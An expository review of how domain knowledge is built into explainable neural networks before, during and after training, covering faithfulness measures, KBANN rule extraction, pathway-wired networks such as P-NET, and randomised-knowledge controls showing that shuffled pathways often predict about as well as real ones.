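# Stages at which domain knowledge is integrated into explainable neural network methods

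## What domain knowledge is, and the three points at which it can enter

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by working through examples. People usually cannot tell from the parameters why a given input led to a given output, and explainable AI is the field that tries to find the reasons. Many of its methods use domain knowledge, which is what people in a subject know independently of the training data, such as which genes act together in a biological pathway, which body parts identify an animal as a horse, or which facts about a loan applicant can change. People can use this knowledge to shape the network before training, to guide training, or to interpret the network afterward. Explanations produced in these three ways can look alike but support different conclusions about the network.

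### How a neural network works

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function $g$:

$$h = g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The result feeds the units of the next layer. The architecture is the number of units, the connections between them, and the function each one applies. The weights (usually taken to include the constants $b$) are the numbers that training adjusts. The hidden activations are the outputs of the units between the input and the final answer, and they change with every input.

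Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct answers. An algorithm calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. It repeats this many times, after which the weights stay fixed. Nothing in this procedure gives a hidden unit a meaning that a person would recognise.

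The review *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) gives three reasons why deep networks are hard to explain. Their behaviour depends on many parameters at once instead of a few explicit rules. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so small changes can interact in complicated ways. A large network can also exploit correlations that predict the training answers but mean nothing to its users. Such a correlation offers a shortcut, a way to get the training answers right without the intended evidence. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) retells a well-known case in which most of the horse pictures in a training set carried a photographer's watermark in the bottom left corner, and the trained classifier based its decision on the watermark instead of the horse.

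### What counts as domain knowledge

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, define knowledge as validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts. It is prior knowledge if it exists already and does not depend on the learning algorithm. Their survey is about methods that take such knowledge from an independent source, write it in a formal language and build it explicitly into the learning process. The sources range from physics to everyday facts to the intuition of specialists. The survey distinguishes eight ways of writing the knowledge down: algebraic equations, differential equations, simulation results, spatial invariances, logic rules, knowledge graphs (networks of named things and the relations between them), probabilistic relations and human feedback.

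In explanation methods, domain knowledge usually takes the form of a graph, a rule, a list of concepts, an annotation or an algorithm. One kind of annotation is a rationale, in which an expert marks the parts of an input that ought to matter. A physician's hunch counts as domain knowledge only once someone has put it into such a form.

Labels are a less clear case. Labelling a picture "horse" requires knowing what a horse looks like, and in that sense all supervised learning uses human knowledge. von Rueden and colleagues leave out ordinary labelling because the knowledge in it does not exist separately from the training data. That seems right for labels that only give the answer to the task, but wrong for additional labels such as "has a mane" and "has hooves" on the same picture, which give information about horses that the task did not require. These additional labels count as domain knowledge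 here, and several of the most widely used methods depend on them.

Domain knowledge can also be incomplete or mistaken. A method that forces a network to follow a bad rule may well produce tidy explanations based on that rule.

### Understandable, believable and true

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a model or its explanation in terms they already use. A small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input) can be understood without further explanation, as Beckh and colleagues point out, but a large one cannot, and a tree of any size is hard to understand if its questions involve quantities that mean nothing to the reader. Stan and colleagues likewise note that writing an explanation in symbols, as a rule or program, does not by itself make it comprehensible, and that its length, layout and choice of terms also matter.

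Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person expects, whether or not the model works that way. If a method explained the horse classifier's answer by outlining the animal's head, mane and legs, viewers would find the explanation plausible, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier relied on the watermark. A faithful explanation would outline the bottom left corner, where the watermark is, although most people would think the method was broken.

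When an explanation labels a hidden unit with a concept such as "mane", the label has concept validity if the unit's activation rises when there is a mane in the picture and falls when there is none. Some papers also call this faithfulness, which can cause confusion because one property can hold without the other. A unit may track manes very well even though the network's answer doesn't depend on it, or the answer may depend heavily on a unit labelled "mane" that responds to watermarks.

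Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to check. Beckh and colleagues note that ground truth is missing in most cases, because having it would require already knowing how the model decides. They suggest that prior knowledge might help by guiding the model along a path from input to answer that people can follow, but they concede that an explanation that makes a model seem clearer may still be wrong. Domain knowledge probably both reduces and increases this danger. An explanation in experts' own vocabulary will tend to look right to them even if the network does not use that vocabulary.

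### Testing faithfulness by deleting and keeping

The common tests change the input and watch the output. Let $s(x)$ be the score, for instance a probability, that the network gives to its predicted class for the input $x$. Let $R$ be the set of features (pixels, words, columns of a table) that an explanation picks out as important. The deletion test removes $R$ and measures how far the score drops:

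$$\text{deletion drop} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R).$$

A large drop favours the explanation; the literature calls this measure comprehensiveness. The sufficiency test does the reverse and removes everything except $R$:

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

A small gap here favours the explanation, because it means the chosen features are almost enough on their own to support the answer. Suppose the horse classifier gives a picture a score of 0.95. If covering the animal lowers the score to 0.90, the deletion drop is 0.05. If covering the watermark lowers it to 0.30, the drop is 0.65. The plausible explanation, that the classifier relies on the animal, has then failed.

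Many methods produce attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed, instead of a plain set of features. One can turn attributions into a set by taking the highest few, or one can test the numbers themselves. A measure named infidelity does the latter. It perturbs the input by some amount $I$, uses the attributions $\phi$ to predict how the score will change, and averages the squared error:

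$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right].$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves with a small example that a faithful explanation need not do well on all three. A model has four features, each on or off, and its score is 20 when all four are on. Switching off only the first feature lowers the score by 12. Switching off only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Three candidate explanations score as follows.

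| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Two highest | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Deletion drop (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner because of how the features combine. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 points and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, so either can largely substitute for the other. An explanation that reports the effect of removing each feature singly is correct about those effects but ranks this pair last. Feature 1 matters a great deal alongside the others but very little without them, since features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of 1. The measures are all correct, but they test different claims about the model, and a list of important features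 doesn't by itself show which claim is meant.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that has been incompletely specified. An explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but the requirement doesn't specify what exactly counts as the explanation's claim, which altered inputs the claim must hold for, or how to combine the results. They rewrite eight published measures in one notation to show that the measures differ in exactly these choices. Two of the studies they cite draw more pessimistic conclusions from the same disagreement. One found some of the measures too unreliable for real use, and the other doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal at all for networks that operate on graphs.

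Their own remedy is to choose according to the purpose of the explanation, and a case from consumer credit shows how much this helps. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by taking the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference profile and dividing it among the applicant's characteristics. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the purpose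 is to help people find errors in their records, the notice lists the wrong reasons. Ranking characteristics by the effect of changing one at a time would fix this case but not every case. If a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

The argument that purpose should decide is persuasive for attributions and sets of input features, which are all that Shanklin and colleagues set out to cover. Two limits matter for methods that use domain knowledge. First, deleting features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the score may then drop because the input is strange rather than because the features mattered. Second, their framework covers only tests that alter the input of a fixed model. An explanation in terms of concepts or algorithms concerns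 what happens between input and output, where two networks with identical outputs may differ. To test it, researchers have to change the hidden activations. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that a method is faithful unless they know what the researchers altered and what they measured.

### The three stages

One can sort methods by what the knowledge changes. An architecture fixes a set of functions, one for each possible setting of the weights. Training selects one of these functions. An explanation method then uses the selected function to produce something for a person to read.

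At the design stage, before training, domain knowledge changes which functions the network can represent. If the architecture has no connection from a gene to a unit, training cannot make that unit respond directly to the gene.

At the training stage knowledge changes which of the available functions training selects. It can do so through labels, through added data or through the loss. von Rueden and colleagues give a general form for the last of these:

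$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k \sum_i L_k(f(x_i), x_i) \Big).$$

The first term is the usual loss, which compares the network's output for each example $x_i$ with the right answer $y_i$. The second penalises complexity. The third measures how badly the function violates the prior knowledge, and the constants $\lambda$ set the relative weights of the terms. The knowledge term does not contain $y_i$, so it can also use unlabelled examples.

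At the post-training stage the weights no longer move, and knowledge changes only how people read the finished network.

An example from the same survey shows the difference. In a lake, deeper water is at least as dense as the water above it. A researcher predicting lake temperatures could build this into the design, for instance with a network that outputs only non-negative increases in density from one depth to the next, which would make violations impossible. The researcher could instead add a penalty to the loss whenever the predicted density falls with depth, which would presumably make violations rarer. Or the researcher could train the network on data alone and count the violations afterwards, which would leave the network unchanged. Stan and colleagues also distinguish penalties from hard constraints, because only hard constraints can guarantee that the network satisfies a condition.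 They add that a heavier penalty brings closer compliance but can reduce accuracy where the conditions are incomplete or wrong.

The stages also differ in what can be revised when an explanation in experts' terms does not fit the network. After training, only the explanation can be revised. In the two earlier stages, the designer can revise the network instead, which is the main attraction of acting early. But wiring in a unit called "mane", or penalising the network for ignoring manes, does not guarantee that the explanation is true, so someone still has to check it.

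### An early example: KBANN

KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), a system from the early 1990s by Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin, went through all three stages. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) presents it as a way to combine expert knowledge with learning from examples. *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes in DNA Sequences* (Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik, 1990) applies it to recognising splice junctions, the boundaries between the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps and those it cuts out when it processes the gene's message. Biologists had rules for spotting these junctions, but the rules were only roughly correct.

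KBANN turned the rules into a network whose layout matched the way the rules depended on one another. For example, a unit can represent "if A and B, then C" if inputs A and B each have a weight of 4 and the constant is −6. The unit switches on when both inputs are on, because the total is 2, but stays off when only one is on, because the total is −2. Changing the constant to −2 would make the same unit represent "if A or B, then C".

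Ordinary training on DNA sequences with known answers then adjusted the weights and so corrected the rules. If training changed the weights in the made-up example to 7 for A and 1 for B, A alone would switch the unit on and B alone would not, so the rule would change from "if A and B" to "if A".

The last step was to extract the corrected rules from the trained network. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that the rules extracted by its method closely reproduced the network's accuracy, were better than those produced by programs that revise symbolic rules directly, and could be understood by people.

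The layout of the network belongs to the design stage. The starting weights do not change which functions the network can represent, but they affect which one training arrives at, so the inserted rules also influenced training. The extraction took place entirely after training.

KBANN also had two problems that later methods still share. First, extracted rules can match the network's accuracy without being faithful to it. Two classifiers that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree in up to 10 per cent of cases if they err on different inputs, so a stronger test is whether the rules and the network agree case by case, errors included. Second, a unit that stood for a particular biological signal when the rules were inserted may stand for something else after training changes its weights. If the extracted rules keep the old name, they may predict the network's answers perfectly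 and still mislead a biologist about what the network detects. The rules' accuracy would not reveal this failure of concept validity.

### How other classifications divide the field

von Rueden and colleagues sort methods by four points at which knowledge can enter: the training data, the hypothesis set (the functions that the architecture allows), the learning algorithm, and the final hypothesis (the trained model). Interpretability was only one of the goals they found in the work they surveyed. Better performance was the usual aim, though researchers who put knowledge into the training data mainly wanted to manage with less data, and those who applied it to the final hypothesis mainly wanted results that agree with what is already known. Beckh and colleagues took over the scheme to study explanations and added a fifth point, the explanation method itself. Stan and colleagues use three categories.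 Extraction derives rules, trees or other symbols from a trained network and leaves the network unchanged. Injection brings symbolic knowledge to bear on the network while it learns. Hybrid systems carry out symbolic reasoning as part of computing each answer. The schemes line up roughly like this.

| Stage | What the knowledge changes | Point of integration | Extraction, injection or hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
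| Design | Which functions the network can represent | Hypothesis set | Injection through the architecture; hybrid |
| Training | Which function training selects | Training data; learning algorithm | Injection through the loss or a symbolic teacher |
| Post-training | How people read the finished network | Final hypothesis; explanation method | Extraction |

The last categories fit least well. *Harnessing Prior Knowledge for Explainable Machine Learning*, by Beckh, Müller and colleagues, is a later version of the 2021 survey. It places concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to an expert's concepts, under the final hypothesis. It places counterfactual explanations with expert constraints (what would have to change for the answer to change) under the explanation method. Neither kind changes the network, and the only apparent difference is that the older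 scheme already had a category for checking a finished model against outside knowledge. That category also includes other kinds of methods. For instance, a program can take an object detector's output and raise its confidence in objects that belong with the others in the picture. This leaves the weights alone and corrects the answers the user receives more than it explains them.

The categories used by Stan and colleagues do not separate design from training. Injection covers both a penalty in the loss and a constraint in the architecture, although they say only the constraint can give a guarantee. The border between injection and hybrids is unclear even within the review. Its main classification lists differentiable logic layers, which build rules into the network's computation, as hybrids, but its comparison with an older list of designs by the computer scientist Henry Kautz puts rules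 compiled into network layers under injection. Stan and colleagues also report that they mistakenly classified a paper on counterfactual explanations as injection and corrected this in an audit, and they expect similar errors near the borders between categories.

The review covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025: 79 on extraction, 71 on injection and 123 on hybrids. Between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025, injection studies rose from 18 to 42 and hybrids from 46 to 69, while extraction studies fell from 37 to 35, although the later period was half a year shorter. Researchers have moved towards building symbols into networks. But these figures can't be used to count studies at each of the three stages, because injection and hybrids both cover design and training. Not all 79 extraction studies use domain knowledge, either. For example, a program can extract symbols by fitting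 a decision tree to a network's answers without consulting an expert. Extraction can also be combined with expert knowledge, as in KBANN.

*How to Tell Deep Neural Networks What We Know* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) divides the methods differently, into changes to the input, the loss and the architecture. It leaves out anything that happens after training because it is about building models, not interpreting them. Input changes are hard to place in a scheme based on stages. For example, a chemist might replace the raw description of a molecule with a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains three fused benzene rings. The network then cannot distinguish molecules that match on every listed feature. That limits which functions of the molecule it can represent, so this counts as a design decision if we classify by what the knowledge changes, even though it looks like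 an operation on data.

They also expect people to combine the different kinds of change in practice, and many methods span two stages. A concept bottleneck, which has to predict named concepts before it predicts the answer, needs a special layer (design) and usually examples labelled with the concepts (training). Concept whitening aligns the directions within a layer with given concepts. Both surveys by Beckh and colleagues place it under the hypothesis set because it swaps one kind of layer for another, but the alignment comes from further training on a separate set of concept-labelled images, so it belongs at least as much to training. Other methods form a loop. An expert inspects a trained network's explanations and marks what is wrong with them, and the marks go into a penalty or new examples for another round of training. For all of these methods, it is sensible to name both stages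 and identify what the knowledge did at each.

### Replacing the knowledge with noise

A network with expert knowledge built in may be more accurate than a plain one, and give convincing explanations, for reasons unrelated to whether the knowledge is true. A biologist's graph may remove nearly all the connections between two layers, which leaves the network fewer ways to memorise chance patterns in the training data. A penalty for attending to the wrong pixels restrains the network whichever pixels it covers. Stan and colleagues list this among the difficulties of some injection methods, because it is unclear whether a gain comes from the knowledge or from generic regularisation, the broad class of techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

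To address this problem, researchers can use a randomised control, in which they replace the domain knowledge with random or irrelevant knowledge of the same form and repeat the experiment with everything else unchanged. They might shuffle which gene belongs to which pathway in a graph of genes and pathways, move expert markings on an image to arbitrary places, or replace pictures that illustrate a concept with pictures that have nothing in common. If the network with shuffled pathways is as accurate as the one with real pathways, the biology did not cause the gain in accuracy. If it also produces an equally confident ranking of "important pathways", the confidence of the original ranking was not evidence that the ranking was correct.

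The strength of this comparison depends on which features of the real graph the random graph preserves. In a real pathway graph, some genes have many connections and most have few. A random graph that spreads its connections evenly lacks this structure, so the real graph could perform better because of its shape alone, regardless of its content. Shuffling the connections while keeping each gene's number of connections gives a stricter test. Training the same network twice also usually gives somewhat different results, so outperforming a single random graph is weak evidence. With 19 random graphs, the real graph would perform best by chance about one time in 20 if its content made no difference.

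The control with random knowledge applies to explanations as well as accuracy. Real and random knowledge may give equal accuracy while only real knowledge produces concepts that match their names. If the explanations differ, the content of the knowledge affected them. This doesn't show that the explanations are faithful, because a method could copy the expert's beliefs into the explanation while making little use of the network. Its explanations would change substantially with the knowledge, so detecting the problem requires keeping the knowledge fixed and randomising the network's weights instead.

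## Before training: networks wired from biological pathways

Pathways are groups of genes and proteins that act together on a task such as repairing DNA or controlling cell division. Biologists have recorded thousands of them in public databases. One of these, Reactome, arranges its pathways in a hierarchy, with narrow processes inside broader ones. A designer can copy the hierarchy into a neural network by giving each gene and pathway its own unit and connecting only those units whose genes or pathways are linked in the database. Researchers call the result a visible, knowledge-primed or biologically informed neural network. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on these networks, 46 of them about cancer, and found that the field had not yet agreed on a name.

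### The mask in P-NET

P-NET, one of the best-known examples, uses DNA data from a prostate tumour to predict whether it is primary or metastatic. The metastatic tumours in its data had also become resistant to hormone-lowering treatment. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, gave each gene three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and deletions. These feed a unit for that gene, and the gene units feed five layers of pathway units that run from narrow processes to broad ones.

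A mask enforces the wiring. Each layer computes

$$h = f\big((M \circ W)x + b\big),$$

where $x$ holds the outputs of the layer below, $W$ the weights and $b$ the constants. The function $f$ (here the hyperbolic tangent) squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The mask $M$ has a 1 wherever Reactome lists a connection and a 0 everywhere else, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries.

Suppose there are three genes, A, B and C, and two pathways. DNA repair contains A and B, and cell division contains B and C. Then, with some made-up weights,

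$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.6 & 1.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M \circ W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a tumour has alterations in A and C but not B, then $x = (1, 0, 1)$. With $b = 0$, the totals are 0.8 for the DNA repair unit and 0.7 for the cell division unit, so their outputs are about 0.66 and 0.60. Without the mask, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.3. The mask multiplies the 0.3 in the top row by zero, so gene C cannot directly influence the DNA repair unit even if training changes that weight.

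P-NET has about 71,000 weights. A network with the same units and every possible connection between neighbouring layers would have more than 270 million.

### Accuracy against dense networks

The data came from 1,013 tumours, 680 primary and 333 metastatic. On tumours held back from training, P-NET classified 83 per cent correctly and had an AUC of 0.93. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one, so guessing scores 0.5. P-NET did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. On two outside collections, it correctly identified 73 per cent of the primary tumours and 80 per cent of the metastatic ones.

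Elmarakeby and colleagues also trained a dense network, in which neighbouring layers are fully connected, with the same number of weights as P-NET. P-NET had the higher average AUC at every training set size from 100 to 811 tumours, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500. A larger network with 14 million weights also performed worse than P-NET.

These comparisons show that the design works well on small datasets, but not that the biological wiring is the reason, because the 2021 paper did not include a control network with equally few connections chosen at random.

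### How genes and pathways get their scores

To rank the units, Elmarakeby and colleagues used DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's output $t$ for a tumour with its output $t_0$ for a reference input. It divides the difference among the units of a layer, so that the scores $C_i$ add up to it:

$$\sum_i C_i = t - t_0.$$

A unit's overall importance is the absolute value of the sum of its scores over all the test tumours. This can hide an influential unit. If a unit raises the output by 0.2 for fifty tumours and lowers it by 0.2 for another fifty, its overall importance is zero.

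Some genes belong to many pathways, and Elmarakeby and colleagues worried that this would inflate these genes' scores. They divided a unit's score by its number of connections if that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. This cutoff is abrupt, since a unit with 100 connections would lose 99 per cent of its score if it were just above the cutoff and nothing if it were just below.

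The top genes included *AR*, *PTEN*, *RB1* and *TP53*, all known to drive prostate cancer, and the less expected *MDM4*. Highly ranked pathways included cell cycle checkpoints and gene regulation by *TP53*. Disabling *MDM4* reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by roughly 50 to 80 per cent. This is good evidence that *MDM4* matters, but it reveals little about the pathway units. It is also unclear how much the network contributed, since a simple count showed that extra copies of *MDM4* were much more common in the resistant tumours.

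### What the wiring guarantees

A biologist can read P-NET's explanations easily because every gene and pathway has a familiar name. The mask guarantees that only a pathway's listed genes can influence its unit, but not that the unit measures the pathway's activity, which concept validity would require. The training data record only whether each tumour was metastatic, not how active a pathway such as DNA repair was in it.

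In the example above, training might shrink the weight from gene A to almost nothing. The DNA repair unit would then depend almost entirely on gene B, which also belongs to cell division, so a high score for "DNA repair" might really be about cell division. The sign of a unit's output is also arbitrary. Because the hyperbolic tangent is symmetric about the origin, reversing the sign of a unit's constant and of every weight into and out of the unit leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the unit's activation then falls where it used to rise.

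Selby and colleagues note that simple gene-to-pathway lists often don't record which genes activate a process and which suppress it. They also point out that some branches of Reactome have fewer levels than P-NET has layers, and that P-NET fills the gaps with placeholder units, each of which transforms the signal again.

Elmarakeby and colleagues examined the activations and found that those of highly ranked units differed more between primary and metastatic tumours than those of lower-ranked units. One would expect this of any unit that helps to classify tumours, whatever it measures.

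### Retraining changes the scores

Training starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to networks that predict equally well in different ways. If two units carry the same information and the prediction depends on the sum of their contributions, one network may give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.1 and 0.9. Biological networks contain many such redundant routes.

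Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, demonstrated the problem on a small simulated network with two redundant units. Over repeated training runs, one unit's importance fell as the other's rose, with a correlation of −0.79. They then added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any single one, and the correlation rose to 0.99. They also trained a network whose units represent proteins and genes to recognise from gene activity whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, had been stimulated through its receptor. With 10 per cent dropout, the median correlation of unit scores between training runs rose from 0.737 to 0.912, while the median AUC changed little, from 0.984 to 0.982.

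In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times from different starting weights. Accuracy stayed about the same and many scores were similar, but a substantial number differed. In the fifth and sixth layers, the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the retrained ones. DTox, a similar network for drug toxicity, was much less stable, with correlations between training runs ranging from −0.98 to 0.98. They also checked the papers for 25 models and found that only one model had been trained repeatedly.

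They recommend averaging the scores over many retrained networks. This seems right for a biologist who wants to learn about the disease, since a random starting point should not affect the conclusion. It is less suitable for explaining a prediction to a patient, because the prediction comes from one network and the average may not describe that network faithfully. Dropout avoids this problem because it changes the network itself.

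### Well-connected units score highly

The few units with very many connections receive information from more genes than the others, so they can score highly whatever the data contain. Fortelny and Bock measured this effect with control inputs, artificial data in which every input predicts the answer equally well. Any differences in importance must then come from the wiring. They subtracted these background scores from the scores for real data.

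Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied the same control to P-NET and added a second, in which they shuffled the labels so that they were unrelated to the tumours' data. The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new tumours. Yet they ranked the units in much the same order each time, with scores about as large as those from the real labels. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48.

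A unit's importance correlated with its reachability, the number of other units from which information can flow to it, directly or indirectly. P-NET's adjustment did not remove this effect, presumably because it counts only direct connections.

Subtracting the shuffled-label scores changed the ranking of genes. *AR* and *MDM4* remained more important than expected from their wiring, but *TP53* fell below its background score. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET to predict metastasis in four cancers. The correction reduced the correlations between scores for different cancers from 0.55 to 0.83 down to −0.02 to 0.47, which they interpret as a gain in specificity.

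The correction is useful, but the corrected score shows only whether a unit matters more than expected from its wiring. A unit that many genes feed into may really carry out much of the computation, and then its original high score is faithful. *TP53* is an established driver of prostate cancer, and it may have many connections in Reactome partly because it matters in so many processes. Its negative corrected score therefore doesn't show that P-NET ignores it. Lower correlations between cancers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because subtracting one noisy score from another lowers correlations even when it removes no bias.

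Some newer work includes such a check from the start. In *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score Associated with Colorectal Cancer*, Allemailem, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether their network's top genes included known cancer genes more often than expected for genes with similar numbers of connections.

### Random pathways predict about as well

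The most extensive randomised control comes from Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*. They found 20 pathway-based models in the literature and could run 15, since the other five lacked working code or usable data. For each one they replaced the real links with random links. If $a_{ij} = 1$ means that gene $i$ belongs to pathway $j$, they shuffled the ones and zeros while preserving

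$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i a_{ij} \ \text{for every pathway } j.$$

The random network therefore has as many links as the real one, and each pathway keeps its size but gets arbitrary members. For models that turn the data into graphs or images, they randomised the graph or image similarly.

They then split each dataset at random 20 times, into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, and ran both versions on each split. The random version generally used the settings already chosen for the real one, which if anything favoured the real pathways. No pathway-informed model did significantly better than its random counterpart, and in three of the 15 the random version did significantly better. The table gives the averages for six of the models. The C-index is the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival, and $R^2$ is the share of variation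 it explains. A perfect model would score 1 on every measure.

| Model | Task | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | Primary or metastatic prostate cancer | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 | None |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 | None |
| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 | None |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 | Random better |
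| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | $R^2$ | 0.801 | 0.806 | Random better |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 | Random better |

P-NET has a range because Caranzano and colleagues shuffled its links in three ways: those between genes and pathways (0.896), those among pathways (0.887), and both (0.892).

To check that these results did not come from one unusual shuffle, Caranzano and colleagues made 30 random versions for five of the models, ran each version 20 times, and found that the original shuffle was typical. They also used these five models to test whether the pathways at least supplied the right number of connections. They removed between 60 and 99 per cent of the possible connections at random and compared the results with those at the pathway-based level. The pathway-based level was never significantly better than the best alternative, and was significantly worse in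 two models. This test is somewhat biased against the pathways, because the researchers chose the best alternative after seeing the test results.

The three results favouring random pathways are fairly weak. Most of the difference in DeepKEGG's average across six kinds of tumour comes from bladder cancer, where the AUC was 0.973 with random pathways and 0.951 with real ones. MPVNN uses a single pathway, and its results vary widely. Random links raised its C-index from 0.651 to 0.746 in colorectal cancer but lowered it from 0.710 to 0.598 in liver cancer. The other 12 models showed no significant difference, but this does not prove that the two versions are equal. P-NET's AUC typically varied by about 0.02 between runs, so a small real advantage could have gone undetected.

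Still, correct pathways seem unlikely to contribute much to accuracy, because the real networks did not outperform the shuffled ones even with a possible advantage. The shuffling did not preserve the number of pathways to which each gene belongs, so the real networks could have done better through their shape alone.

Arbitrary groups of genes may work because many genes carry a shared signal. Allemailem and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Venet and colleagues that most random sets of genes, if large enough, predict how patients with cancer will fare. The activity of many genes rises and falls with how fast cells are dividing, so almost any large group reflects this rate to some extent. This may explain the results for models that use gene activity, but not for P-NET, whose inputs are mutations and copy numbers. Caranzano and colleagues suggest other reasons: pathway databases omit important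 genes, and they describe pathways as fixed although disease can change them.

Not all studies agree on whether real pathways improve accuracy. Selby and colleagues report that performance dropped clearly when Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, replaced P-NET's connections with random ones. Fortelny and Bock's T-cell network also generally predicted less well after they shuffled its connections. However, in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-wrote the original P-NET paper, found that their new version and a random sparse network had similar accuracy. The effect of real pathways on accuracy probably depends on the data and on how one builds the random network, but in most of these comparisons it is small or absent.

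*Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* (May 2026) associates pathway knowledge with accuracy and stability, and the two best methods in the benchmark, DeePathNet and DeepKEGG, both use pathways. DeepKEGG's success is poor evidence that the biological content of pathways helps, however, because it is one of the three models that did better with random pathways. P-NET did badly in the same benchmark, which attributes the result to sparse connections that keep pathways from exchanging information.

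### Were the explanations tested too?

Caranzano and colleagues also asked whether random networks could still find genes known to be involved in a disease. They compared four models.

- In DeepKEGG, the 100 most important features included 21 with known links to tumours when the pathways were real and 20 when they were random.
- In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes contributed significantly to the predictions of both versions.
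- In PASNet and BINN, the feature rankings from the two versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56.

They conclude that pathway-informed models have no clear advantage in interpretability. The evidence does not support so broad a conclusion, because all four comparisons rank input features and none ranks pathways. They excluded a fifth model, PathCNN, because its explanations name whole pathways, and those names no longer refer to anything after randomisation. Yet the pathway units are the main reason for building such a network, since many methods can rank genes without any wiring.

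Even the gene-level results are less clear than they look. Counts of 21 and 20 do not show that the two versions found the same features. A correlation of 0.4 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well two training runs of the real network agree. If their correlation is also about 0.4, the pathways make no difference to the ranking, but if it is 0.9, the pathways matter a great deal.

The accuracy results show that good predictions are not enough to establish that a network's units are named correctly. In a randomly wired network, the "DNA repair" unit would receive an arbitrary set of genes, yet the network would predict about as well.

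Fortelny and Bock came closer to testing the hidden units. Before any correction for wiring, their shuffled networks ranked known T-cell regulators about as highly as the real network did, even when trained on the artificial control inputs. High rankings for known regulators were therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything about T cells. After the correction, the real network was among the best at identifying known regulators, and the shuffled networks that matched it had notably similar wiring. This is modest evidence that the content of the knowledge improved the explanations. However, the network's hidden units represent single proteins and genes, and it is unclear whether the result holds for whole pathways.

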